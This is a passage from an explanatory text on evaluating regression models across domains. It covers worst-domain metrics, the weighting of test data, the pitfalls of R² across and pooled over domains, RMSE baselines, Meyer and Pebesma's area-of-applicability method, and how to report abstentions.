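The worst-domain figure is the least stable of the three. In this example it rests on 20 rows, and with normally distributed errors the mean squared error of 9 would have a standard error of nearly 3. The figure also tends to get worse as the number of domains grows, because there are more chances of a bad one. With thousands of domains, a percentile is more stable than the worst case. For product reviews, *WILDS* uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8 percent when the average was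 71.9 percent.

Even the sign of a result can depend on how the test data are weighted. Zaveri's main measure weighted the two datasets equally, and the selection rule gained 0.10 percentage points. If the 14 domains had been weighted equally instead, the rule would have lost about 0.05 points, because ten of them belong to the dataset on which it did worse. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but an analyst who chose the weights after seeing the results could have reported either a gain or a loss.

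Averages within a domain can hide a similar problem. When Lawal and colleagues tested a deep ensemble under soft shift, where source and target overlapped, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 percent of the time overall but only 81 percent in the worst subgroup. For three of their datasets, the subgroups were bands of the variable that had shifted, such as the age of concrete, so reporting results by bands of that variable is a sensible default.

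### The trouble with R² across domains

As with the concrete strengths, $R^2$ depends on how much the outcomes vary. If the baseline is the domain's own average, an RMSE of 1 gives an $R^2$ of $1-1/4=0.75$ in a domain where the outcome variance is 4, and $1-1/1.25=0.20$ where it is 1.25. The model therefore seems to fail in the second domain, even though its RMSE is the same in both.

Pooling the domains can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two equally large domains have outcomes that average 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1.25 around its own average. A model that predicts 0 for every row in the first and 10 for every row in the second explains none of the variation within either domain, so its $R^2$ is zero in both. But the pooled outcomes have a variance of 26.25, so the pooled $R^2$ is 0.95. That figure may be useful to someone mapping a whole continent who wants to know how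 regions differ, but it is worthless to a hospital that wants to tell its own patients apart. *WILDS* guards against this problem in its satellite task by computing the correlation separately for urban and rural places and reporting the lower one.

A report is clearer if it gives the RMSE for every domain in the outcome's units, next to that of a simple baseline. In the first example, predicting each domain's own average gives an RMSE of 2.0 in one domain and 1.1 in the other, while the model's RMSE is 1.0 in both. That baseline uses the test outcomes, so nobody could have applied it in advance. A second baseline should be one the user could have used instead of the model, such as the training average, a linear regression or the formula already in service. Comparison with the icebreaker's three-coefficient formula would have immediately shown how poorly the tuned tree ensembles performed.

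### Stating where the result applies

No set of test domains covers every input the model may meet. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, set out how to find a model's area of applicability, where its validation error should still hold:

1. Scale every input by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, then multiply it by its importance in the fitted model.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest training row, and divide it by the average distance between training rows. They call the result the dissimilarity index.
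3. Compute the same index for every training row, using only rows from other cross-validation folds.
4. Set the threshold at $Q_3+1.5(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of the training rows' indices.

Inputs at or below the threshold are inside the area. For example, if the quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6, so an input with an index of 0.9 is outside.

They tested the rule on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, using random forests. On average, the true error matched the cross-validation error inside the area but was considerably higher outside it. In one task, where the outcome ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, while the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

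Meyer and Pebesma also plot the error against the dissimilarity index, because a yes-or-no boundary discards information. They slide a window along the held-out rows in order of dissimilarity, compute the RMSE in each window and fit a curve that can only rise. To include more distant cases, they repeat the cross-validation with folds made from ever larger clusters of inputs. In one example, this raised the highest index on the curve from 0.50 to 0.79. A user who can tolerate an RMSE of 0.1 can then use the curve to find how far from the training data the model is accurate enough.

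The curve predicts error at individual places only roughly. Across the simulations, its predictions inside the area had an average $R^2$ of 0.21 with the true error. The index also doesn't account for how many training rows are nearby, so one isolated row can bring its surroundings inside the area. Meyer and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the local density of training rows. The method cannot detect a conditional shift because it uses only inputs, and nearly all the winter readings from the air sensor were within the earlier range on every input.

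Outside the area, the model can abstain from predicting. The one method in the engineering study that could abstain did so in 85 percent of cases under hard shift, which was mostly appropriate because the source data contained no information about those cases. The predictions it did make were not always reliable. For older concrete, it made predictions for about eight cases per run, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true strength in only 67 percent of them.

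An RMSE for the answered cases means little without the share of cases the model declined, because a model can lower its error by declining difficult cases. The outcomes are known in the test domains, so the analyst can also report the error the model would have made on the declined cases. If that error is no higher than the error on the answered cases, the threshold is too strict. Someone still has to deal with each declined case, and Lawal and colleagues list the options as a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review or a new measurement.
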